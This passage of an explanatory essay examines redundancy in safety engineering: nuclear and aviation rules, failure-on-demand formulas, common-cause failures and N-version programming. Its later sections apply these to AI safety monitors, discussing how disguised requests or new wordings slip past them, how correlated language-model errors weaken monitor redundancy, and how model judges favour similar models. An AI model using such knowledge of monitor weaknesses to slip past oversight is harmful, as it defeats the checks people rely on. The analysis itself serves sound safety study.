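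The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts such claims but considers them a demanding way to make a safety case. For metal components that need the highest reliability, its assessment principles call for evidence that the component is as free of defects as possible and that it would tolerate any it has. These demands overlap deliberately, so although careful manufacture should prevent cracks, the designer must assume that inspectors missed one and show that the vessel would still hold.

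Designers seeking UK approval have expressed this tolerance as a ratio, the defect size margin:

margin = critical crack size at end of life ÷ (crack size that inspection reliably finds + expected growth in service).

The usual target is for the crack size that would break the vessel to be twice the largest size an undetected crack could reach during the vessel's life. If a crack would have to reach 25 mm to break the vessel, and cracks could grow by 2 mm over the vessel's life, inspectors must be able to find any crack larger than 10.5 mm, because 25 ÷ (10.5 + 2) = 2. The designer also has to support these figures with material tests, pressure tests and trials of the inspection method on samples with known flaws. Monitoring during operation should warn if the steel is deteriorating. An assessor then makes an engineering judgement from all of this evidence, not from a calculated failure probability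 alone.

This approach is much like the medical standard's approach to high-integrity components, but it involves a harder search for evidence that the main claim is wrong. It still depends on people doing the inspections properly. In guidance that Basic and Vrbanic summarise, the Western European regulators warn that claims to have practically eliminated an accident may rest on assumptions about testing and inspection, which designers need to acknowledge.

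### The argument for qualifying by number

A designer who has to install a backup for an extremely reliable part may reasonably ask what it is for. The argument for accepting the part on its failure probability has three premises:

1. What matters about a design is its risk, meaning how often it will cause harm and how severe the harm will be.
2. A good enough single safeguard gives the same risk as a redundant pair. If two independent safeguards each fail on 1 demand in 100, for instance, a single one that fails on 1 in 10,000 matches them.
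3. Regulators should treat designs with the same risk in the same way.

It follows that a regulator who accepts the pair should accept the single safeguard.

The premise about risk is fairly hard to reject, and aviation regulators partly rely on it when they set probability limits according to severity. Treating equal risks equally is also reasonable. The main problem is the claim that the risks are equal, because a regulator has only estimates of them, and an error in an estimate matters more when there is only one safeguard.

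Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis of any given safeguard is badly wrong, and that the safeguard then fails on 1 demand in 10. The single safeguard's overall failure probability is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01,

about 100 times the stated figure. For each member of the pair it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. If the errors and the failures are independent, the pair fails with probability 0.019² ≈ 0.00036, less than four times the stated figure. Two designs that looked identical on paper now differ by a factor of 28. The advantage shrinks if the same mistake affects both analyses, and disappears if it also makes both safeguards fail on the same demands.

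The FAA notes that data on aircraft component failure rates are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates, and that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. It does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of flight crew errors. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ threshold in a calculation does not help if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

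A defender of the argument can answer that the regulator should include this doubt in the number and demand a safeguard whose overall failure probability is 1 in 10,000. That is fair in principle, but the analysis must then have less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and evidence of that quality is difficult to obtain for any new technology.

Unforeseen failure modes are even harder to quantify. The FAA warns that a standard component-by-component analysis usually covers only the dominant failure modes. Its example is an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal's path, which can defeat the fault monitor. An analyst who overlooks this failure mode will calculate too low a probability of failure.

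Sometimes a failure mode is known but people underestimate it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel in part of the pressure vessel's lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. Engineers had known for years that boric acid corrodes this steel, but the plant's staff had not removed the deposits or recognised what was happening underneath. A calculation that assumed proper inspection and cleaning would have given a reassuring answer the whole time the steel was corroding.

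### What redundancy costs

Defenders of accepting a single safeguard on its stated failure probability make a stronger argument when they point out that a second safeguard costs money, needs maintenance and can itself go wrong. Suppose either of two channels can shut down a reactor, and each causes one false shutdown every ten years on average. Together they miss fewer real emergencies than one would, but they cause a false shutdown every five years.

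False alarms and unwanted actions can themselves be dangerous, and the IAEA requires designers to count spurious action as a type of failure. Extra locks on a thrust reverser make it less likely to deploy in flight but may also make it more likely to stay shut on landing. Canada's aviation regulator asked the FAA to emphasise this balance in the revised rule. The FAA agreed that the balance was important but considered that existing requirements already covered it. IAEA guidance also warns that overly conservative assumptions can lead to constraints that make components less reliable.

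The benefits of redundancy also vary between systems. The best evidence comes from staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over US reactor regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission. They used computer models of plants to study how redundancy in different systems affected the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reports that the effect varied by two orders of magnitude. Removing redundancy greatly increased the frequency in some cases and made virtually no difference in others.

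These results show that a uniform requirement for redundancy wastes effort in some places. They do not show that it is safe to trust a lone safeguard where failure would be catastrophic, and they come from probabilistic models with the same weaknesses as any other failure estimate. The committee also pointed out that, independent of such models, searching for the worst single failure makes designers study a system's weaknesses methodically, which has generally led to robust designs.

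The committee did not consider the single-failure criterion sufficient. Redundancy alone may not protect against failures with a common cause, several independent failures or repeated human error, and the NRC had already had to add rules for cases such as a total loss of AC power.

### The search for an alternative

The study behind the committee's letter led to a paper for the commissioners, the NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005), also known as SECY-05-0138. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the draft compared the existing practice of changing requirements one issue at a time with three broader alternatives:

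- Designers would use estimated accident frequencies to decide which failures to assume. They could drop very rare sequences if the combined frequency of everything dropped was small, and might have to add others.
- The NRC would relax redundancy requirements for components with little effect on safety.
- Plant operators would set a reliability target for each safety function, with more redundancy and diversity against frequent events than against rare ones.

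The last of these alternatives comes closest to qualification by number. The staff recommended none of them, and the committee agreed that a choice would be premature. The staff had not consulted industry and other interested parties enough to know whether the benefits would justify the work. The alternatives also affected one another, since changing how much redundancy a system needs could alter the accident analyses that assume that redundancy.

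In their summary of the study, Basic and Vrbanic write that a new regulation would need a convincing reason to believe that certain probabilities were low and would stay low, and a procedure for what to do if they changed. Suppose the NRC licenses a plant with one pump instead of two because the pump fails on only 1 demand in 10,000, and ten years of records then suggest 1 in 1,000. The plant has the same equipment, but the justification for its licence has gone. Someone must decide whether the operator has broken a rule, and whether the reactor may keep running in the meantime. The committee noted that nobody had yet worked out what "noncompliance" with a reliability target would mean. Compliance with a rule requiring two pumps is much easier to check, because an inspector can see whether the second pump is there.

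In 2006 the NRC folded this work into a broader plan for new reactor regulations. The idea returned in a more permissive form in July 2026, when the NRC proposed a rule titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The rule responds to a presidential order to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". It would let applicants propose their own risk-informed criteria in place of existing ones, and depart from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. The General Design Criteria include single-failure requirements, so an applicant could presumably argue for one safeguard where two are now required.

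The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that Nieh expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. If the provisions survive, applicants who rely on a low failure probability will have to show in their applications why it will stay low, and NRC staff will have to decide what happens if it does not stay low.

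## Redundancy and the need to know when a safeguard has failed

An inspector can see that a plant has a backup pump without knowing whether it would start. Suppose a chemical tank has two relief valves, either of which can release enough pressure to prevent an explosion. One rusts shut, but nobody notices because the pressure never rises far enough for it to be needed, so the managers still believe that both valves work. If the other valve sticks months later, the tank has no protection, and the managers won't know until the pressure rises.

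From March onwards, the tank is no safer than one with a single valve. It may be less safe, because managers who think they have a spare may postpone the inspection, and would probably inspect more often if they knew they had only one valve.

### Testing one safeguard and testing two

Let λ be a safeguard's failure rate and T the time between tests. While λt is small, the probability that the safeguard has failed by time t after a test is about λt. If a demand is equally likely to come at any moment, the average probability of failure on demand is the average of λt over the interval:

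PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = (1/T) × λT²/2 = λT/2.

Now suppose there are two such safeguards, either of which is enough, and someone tests both on the same day. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², so

PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (1/T) × λ²T³/3 = (λT)²/3.

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years of continuous service, and each safeguard is tested every year, then T is 8,760 hours and λT is 0.00876. A single safeguard fails on about 4.4 × 10⁻³ of demands, or 1 in 230, and a pair fails on about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 39,000. If one of the pair is already broken and nobody knows, the failure probability rises to 4.4 × 10⁻³, about 170 times what the owners believe it is.

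Brissaud and Oliveira (2015) warn in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* that analysts must combine the two safeguards' failure probabilities at each moment before averaging over time. Squaring the average for one safeguard gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because both safeguards are least reliable in the weeks before the joint test, when most of the risk falls. Testing them six months apart avoids this coincidence and lowers the average to 5(λT)²/24, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, with the same number of tests.

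Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the average probability of failure on demand by a factor of 12 for one safeguard, to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, and by a factor of 144 for the pair, to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, because the pair's formula squares the test interval T. But if nobody tests the pair during a twenty-year service life, its average probability of failure on demand is about 9 × 10⁻³, twice that of a single safeguard tested yearly. On these figures, a company that can afford either a second valve or a yearly test should choose the test.

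### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the safeguards work at the start, that λ stays constant and that λT is small. They also assume that tests and repairs take no time and do no damage, and that demands are no more frequent when a safeguard is broken. The formula for the pair also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but real pairs seldom do so completely.

The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) describes the constant failure rate as a useful approximation for a component's useful life, before wear sets in. It adds that industrial databases often include failures with other causes and so tend to overstate the rate of random hardware failures, which is at least an error on the safe side.

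Assuming that a test finds every fault is more dangerous. Lifting a relief valve by hand shows that it is not stuck, but not that it would open at the right pressure. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) treats a barrier as new after each full test, and suggests replacing the whole barrier where no full test is possible. Replacement is expensive, but it removes the old valve's hidden faults.

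Brissaud and Oliveira classify dangerous faults by what reveals them. Automatic diagnostics reveal some at once, periodic tests reveal others, and some are discovered only when the safeguard fails to respond to a real demand. In their example systems, periodic tests find either 90% or 70% of the faults that the diagnostics miss.

*Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) gives a formula for this situation. If tests find a share E of faults and the last test was at time t₀, the probability that the safeguard still works at time t is

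e^(−Eλ(t − t₀)) × e^(−(1 − E)λt).

Each test restarts the clock for the faults it can find. For the rest, the clock runs from the day of installation. The table applies this to the safeguards above over a service life of twenty years:

| Safeguards | Share of faults that tests find | PFDavg, yearly tests | PFDavg, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One | 90% | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 9.1 × 10⁻³ |
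| Two | 100% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two | 90% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Moving from yearly to monthly testing makes the pair 144 times less likely to fail on demand if the tests are perfect. If the tests miss a tenth of the faults, the same change cuts the probability by less than half, because the missed faults accumulate for twenty years however often the mechanic repeats the test. An owner in this position gains more from improving the test than from running it more often.

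### The 2024 aviation rules on latent failures

Before 2024, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could cause a catastrophe when combined with just one more failure. The agency attributes some accidents and incidents partly to weak design standards for latent failures. Its revised section 25.1309 covers "significant" latent failures, those that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more other failures or events.

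The manufacturer must eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical. In the FAA's guidance, this means using current technology to detect the failure and alert the crew, so that it is no longer latent. Where that is not practical, the manufacturer must minimise the time the failure can go undetected. The FAA prefers checks by the pilot or the system itself, for example at power-up or before the first flight of the day, to maintenance tasks at long intervals.

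One acceptable way to show that the exposure is short enough is to meet the condition

failure rate × exposure time ≤ 1/1000.

A component with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour may therefore go 1,000 hours between checks. The safeguard in the worked example would fail this criterion if tested yearly (λT = 0.00876) but pass if tested monthly (λT = 0.00073). The product λT is the probability that the component has failed by the end of the interval, so the average probability over the interval is half as large. A manufacturer can also comply by showing that the failure would never stay latent for more than one flight.

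The FAA originally proposed to require a limit of 1/1000 for all significant latent failures that a manufacturer could not eliminate, except where this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a latent failure that was dangerous only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and moved the general limit into its guidance, which accepts a longer exposure if meeting the limit would require complicated work beside the runway, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes than in a workshop.

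The limit remains binding for catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could be latent for more than one flight. For these, the manufacturer must show three things:

- Further fault tolerance, such as another backup or a failure monitor, is impractical.
- Once the latent failure has happened, the remaining failures that could complete the catastrophe have a combined probability of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
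- The latent failures that could combine with any one active failure have probabilities that add up to no more than 1/1000.

The combination must also meet the general limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophe. The FAA illustrates this with a pair of failures. If the probability that the latent failure is present is 10⁻³, the other failure must have a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour or less, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the other failure has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent one may have a probability of only 10⁻⁴. A latent failure with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour must then be checked for every 100 hours instead of every 1,000. A manufacturer cannot reach both limits at once, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ is ten times too high.

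A longer example in the guidance includes combinations of failures that meet the probability limit for a catastrophe but still do not comply. In one, a latent failure with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4 × 10⁻³. The other failure has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which brings the combination down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the design does not comply until the manufacturer shortens the interval between checks to 250 hours. In another combination, a check every 10 hours keeps the probability of the latent failure down to 10⁻⁵, but the remaining failure has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate is too high for an aircraft that has already lost its other protection, even though the aircraft will rarely be in that state.

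The separate limits are needed because an average over the fleet can hide a few very unsafe aircraft. A design could reach an average failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with one aircraft in ten flying with a failed backup, provided the remaining part failed only once in 10⁸ hours. If the manufacturer had overestimated that part's reliability, the people in those aircraft would have nothing else to protect them.

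If the safety assessment depends on a check, manufacturers must now include it in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance limits, which was already industry practice. But the FAA considers periodic checks undesirable and does not accept them as a substitute for practical and reliable failure monitoring.

### When the indicator fails

If an alarm reveals every fault in a safeguard as soon as it happens, and repairs take 24 hours, as in some of Brissaud and Oliveira's cases, then with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour the safeguard is out of action for about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. One safeguard with a perfect alarm is therefore about as dependable as two safeguards with a yearly test. The owners may be able to do even better, because once they know about the fault they can empty the tank or ground the aircraft until the repair is finished.

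An alarm can also fail, and a broken alarm is as silent as a working one when there is no fault. Suppose the indicator has its own failure rate λᵢ and is tested once a year together with the safeguard. A fault goes unnoticed if the indicator fails first and the safeguard fails afterwards. The probability of this by time t is λλᵢt²/2, and its average over the year is λλᵢT²/6. If the indicator fails at the same rate as the safeguard, this average is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the contribution from repair time gives a total of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, still more than a hundred times lower than with the yearly test alone.

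An indicator that cannot detect some kinds of fault is a bigger problem. If it misses 10% of faults and only the yearly test finds those, they add 0.1 × 4.4 × 10⁻³ = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, about twelve times everything else combined. It therefore makes sense to check which faults an indicator can detect before checking how often it breaks.

The FAA regulates the indicator as part of the safety system. If an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the combination of that failure and a failed indicator must be extremely improbable. Loss of the indicator is also a failure condition of its own, and the manufacturer must class it as "major" unless it can justify another class. The manufacturer must verify that the sensors and logic detect the fault in all the relevant flight phases and conditions, that the crew will recognise the signal, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and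 in time.

False alarms matter because people can learn to ignore an indicator that is usually wrong. A safeguard with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour fails about once in 114 years. If its indicator gives one false alarm a year, only about 1 alarm in 115 is genuine, and a technician could respond to these alarms for an entire career without finding a fault. For similar reasons, the FAA requires manufacturers to assess nuisance alerts. It also allows them to suppress some alerts at moments such as take-off, when distracting the crew may be more dangerous than leaving them uninformed.

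A genuine alarm is also of little use until someone acts on it. If the technician takes 30 days to respond, the safeguard's average unavailability rises to 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. A perfect test every 60 days, with prompt repairs and no alarm, would give the same average unavailability.

Nuclear codes address this delay by limiting how long a plant may run with a safeguard that its operators know is out of service. Basic and Vrbanic describe IAEA guidance under which a plant's operating limits state the minimum working equipment and what operators must do, and how quickly, if they have less, such as reducing power or shutting down. Finland goes further for some functions, including removing heat from the reactor after a shutdown. The systems that do this must still work if one component fails while another is out for repair. This can require a third pump where a simple single-failure rule would require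 two.

### Failures that nobody can detect

Some faults trigger no alarm and show up in no test. For example, a relay contact may carry current only in a real emergency, with no safe way to test it beforehand. Its exposure time is then the whole life of the plant, and nobody can check the failure probability calculated from λT.

The nuclear single-failure criterion avoids this calculation by assuming that such faults are already present. According to Basic and Vrbanic, a safety system must usually do its job despite all of the following at once:

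- every identifiable failure that operators have no means of detecting, including failures in components that nobody tests
- every failure and unwanted action that causes the accident or results from it
- one further failure, with everything that it causes.

Suppose two emergency pumps each have a relay with an undetectable fault that would keep the pump from starting. The designer has to assume that both relays have failed, which leaves no pumps, so the design does not comply even before the designer assumes the single failure. The designer can add a test that exercises the relays, change the circuit so that a broken relay trips an alarm, or provide another way of starting the pumps. If a test becomes possible, the fault no longer counts as undetectable and the designer may assume only one failure at a time, which is a strong reason to make faults detectable.

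The nuclear single-failure standard from the engineering society IEEE (2014) applies only to failures that an analyst has identified, and it includes an annex of examples to help analysts find them. The analysis therefore leaves out any undetectable fault in the plant that nobody has thought of.

The IAEA allows important equipment that operators cannot test or monitor as much as they would like, but the designer must give a robust technical justification. The justification can rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on reference items or validated calculations, and must include conservative safety margins or other precautions against unanticipated failures. This is less strict than assuming that the equipment has failed, and it relies more on the reviewer's judgement.

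Aircraft manufacturers can choose an approach much like the nuclear one. The FAA waives the duty to eliminate or minimise a significant latent failure if the system would still meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous outcomes with that failure already present, meaning its probability is set to 1. Because the ban on single failures still applies, the aircraft must then survive any one further failure. This requires more redundancy, but the safety case no longer depends on how often mechanics perform a check or how well the check works.

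### Monitors that detect harm and checks that detect broken monitors

Engineers use the word "monitor" for two things. On an aircraft, a failure monitor checks a safeguard and signals when it stops working. An AI company's monitor checks requests for signs of harm, so it is itself the safeguard, and the company needs another way to tell when it breaks. If the monitor blocks nothing for a week, there may have been no dangerous requests, or an update may have disconnected it.

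The company can find out whether the monitor has failed by regularly sending a request that it should block. It can check its access control by trying to reach a forbidden machine from the agent's computer. Suppose a faulty update disables the monitor once every two years on average, and the company repairs it as soon as a test request gets through. The monitor would then be down about 0.5% of the time with weekly tests and about 0.003% of the time with hourly tests.

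These tests don't reduce the mistakes a monitor makes while it is running normally. If it misses 2 dangerous requests in 1,000 when it is working, its overall probability of failure on demand is about 0.0068 with weekly tests and 0.0020 with hourly ones. Testing every minute would hardly improve on that. To reduce the remaining 0.0020, the company has to improve the monitor or add another safeguard.

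A second monitor that reads the model's answers is a backup, and it can also reveal faults in the first if someone compares their decisions. When the second monitor blocks an answer to a request that the first let through, the disagreement is a sign that the first has failed. A company that records only the total number of blocked conversations would miss these disagreements, and could run for months on one working monitor while believing it had two.

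Test requests also have limited coverage, like the mechanic's test of the relief valve. They reveal when a monitor has stopped working altogether, but they reveal a specific weakness only if somebody thought to test for it. If a new wording defeats the monitor, only a real demand could reveal the fault, and even that may not be enough. A dangerous request can get through without anyone noticing, whereas everyone notices when a tank bursts because its relief valve was stuck.

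## Whether two safeguards fail independently

Two relief valves, each with a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and tested yearly, both fail on about 1 demand in 39,000 if their failures are independent. If both contain springs from one faulty batch, they may stick in the same month, and the second valve adds very little protection.

Two failures, A and B, are independent if knowing that B has happened does not change the probability of A. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). A designer who multiplies two failure probabilities to get the probability of both is assuming that the failures are independent, whether or not anyone has checked.

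### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Redundancy means adding a second valve to the tank. Diversity means using a different design for the second valve, so that one design mistake does not disable both. Separation means keeping the valves apart, so that one fire or one careless mechanic does not reach both. Two identical valves at opposite ends of the tank are separate but share every design flaw. Two valves of different makes are diverse, but if they sit on the same short pipe, a single blockage disables both.

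A second copy of an AI monitor in another data centre will keep working if the first copy's data centre loses power, but it will miss the same dangerous requests. A monitor built on another developer's model may catch some of those requests, but both monitors will fail if they run on the same server and it goes down.

Aviation rules require the designer to show that failures are independent. Suppose that losing both of an aircraft's hydraulic pumps would destroy it, and that each pump fails with probability 10⁻⁵ on a one-hour flight. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit for a catastrophe. But without evidence that the pumps fail independently, the FAA counts the two failures as one, and the design violates the ban on catastrophic single failures.

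The FAA describes three kinds of study that can supply this evidence. A zonal analysis examines equipment installed close together, including how a maintenance error on one system could affect its neighbour. A particular risk analysis covers outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. A common mode analysis looks for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. The agency warns that systems may not be independent in practice, in which case the applicant has to show that the remaining dependence is acceptable.

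### The beta-factor

Where independence is incomplete, engineers estimate how much the safeguards share. The beta-factor model divides each safeguard's failure rate into a part (1 − β)λ that affects it alone and a part βλ that disables both safeguards at once. For shared failures the pair is no better than one safeguard, so they contribute βλT/2. The formula for a pair, which exida, a functional-safety company, gives in a slightly different notation, is

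PFDavg = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If the two valves share 5% of their failures, β = 0.05 and λT = 0.00876, so

PFDavg = (0.95 × 0.00876)²/3 + 0.05 × 0.00876/2 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

With shared failures included, the pair fails on about 1 demand in 4,100 instead of 1 in 39,000, and shared failures account for nine tenths of the total. Even if β were 0.6%, shared failures would contribute as much to the total as independent failures.

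Adding safeguards or testing them more often helps much less when they can fail from a shared cause. A third valve would reduce the average failure probability from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to only 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ with β = 0.05, compared with about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ if all three were independent. Monthly tests improve the pair by a factor of 13 instead of 144. The simple model underestimates the benefit of the third valve because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all the valves. In *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, Lundteigen and Rausand multiply the shared term by a factor that depends on how many safeguards there are and how many have to work.

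Two safeguards can fail from the same cause at different times. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish a shock, which disables both safeguards at once, from a shared stress such as heat, humidity or vibration, which wears them down over time. A shared stress may leave time to prevent the second failure. If damp air corrodes two valves so that one sticks in March and the other would stick in June, a mechanic who finds the first stuck in April can replace both.

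The stated risk is almost proportional to β, so a designer who halves β on weak evidence nearly halves the stated risk. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its β values for the Norwegian petroleum industry on operational experience with specific types of equipment, and there is no comparable record for AI monitors.

### Programs written by different people

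Similar parts usually wear out at different times, but every copy of a program contains the same design mistakes from the start. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy, hoping that different people would make different mistakes. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system accepts the output that a majority of them produce.

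Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference version.

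Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the expected number of inputs with shared failures would be about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent replication. The difference was far too large to be chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

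Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, so having the same teaching does not explain the result.

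A likelier explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose 99% of dangerous requests are easy, and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of them, while the other 1% are so well disguised that it misses half. Its overall miss rate is about 0.6%. Add a second monitor with the same miss rates that shares no parts, data or designers with the first, and let chance decide separately whether each catches a given request. Multiplying the overall rates suggests that both miss about 1 request in 28,000. In fact they both miss

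0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025,

or 1 in 400, because the disguised requests cause trouble for both. Separation cannot remove this kind of dependence. The second monitor has to find different requests difficult.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called its programming process casual, its problem small and its testing inadequate. They also cited a UCLA study in which identical faults had been rare.

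In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. A voter compares only outputs, and in their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs had caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

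The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from another experiment, in which four universities produced 20 programs. Eckhardt and colleagues, who included one of Knight and Leveson's critics, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that these programs also did not fail independently. The critics were right that an experiment on one small problem, programmed by students, cannot show whether failures are independent in all software, but Knight and Leveson had said this in their original paper.

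Knight and Leveson's data show that extra versions improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if failures were independent. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. With independent failures, the published failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on about 1. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, while a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

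More testing cannot easily confirm a combined failure probability that assumes two safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

AI has made extra versions cheap, which has revived interest in the idea. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 programs in each of three languages from the 1986 specification. Shape of Code gives the number of inputs on which two or more of the accepted programs failed:

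| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust their joint failures exceeded the prediction by a larger factor. The three observed counts are nearly equal, possibly because the same few hundred inputs caused failures in every language. If so, changing the programming language would add diversity without affecting safety. The common specification may also be partly responsible, and the blog's author knows of no published study that separates its effect from the programmers'.

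### Errors that language models share

If two monitors are both language models, whether they fail independently depends on whether language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

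Using models from different companies reduced their agreement only a little. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when from different developers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

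These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not beta-factors. Two monitors that can only block or allow always give the same wrong answer when both miss a dangerous request, because the only way to miss it is to allow it. Mistakes in a test's answer key can also look like errors that all the models share.

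Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure closer to what a safety engineer needs. Error consistency compares how often two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be, c_exp:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the real figure is 91%, then k = 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The researchers refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar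 mistakes, beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

Similarity also matters when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues asked models to judge written answers without seeing the correct ones, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version. The effect persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a company uses a model to monitor a closely related one, the monitor may therefore be most likely to accept the errors that both models make.

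Both studies used models that are now old, and tested them on exam questions rather than dangerous requests. A test from October 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

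The rule for combining answers therefore makes a large difference. In an exam, nobody knows in advance which of the 15 models is right, but a company can block a request whenever *any* monitor flags it, so a dangerous request gets through only if all of them miss it. This rule also causes more false alarms. If 15 monitors each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they block about 14%. Correlation lowers that figure, because the monitors then tend to block the same harmless requests.

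### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the argument to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so safety requires several. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ when their failures are independent and 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. The risk therefore depends heavily on what the techniques have in common.

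To find out, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice, namely training a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on labels from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

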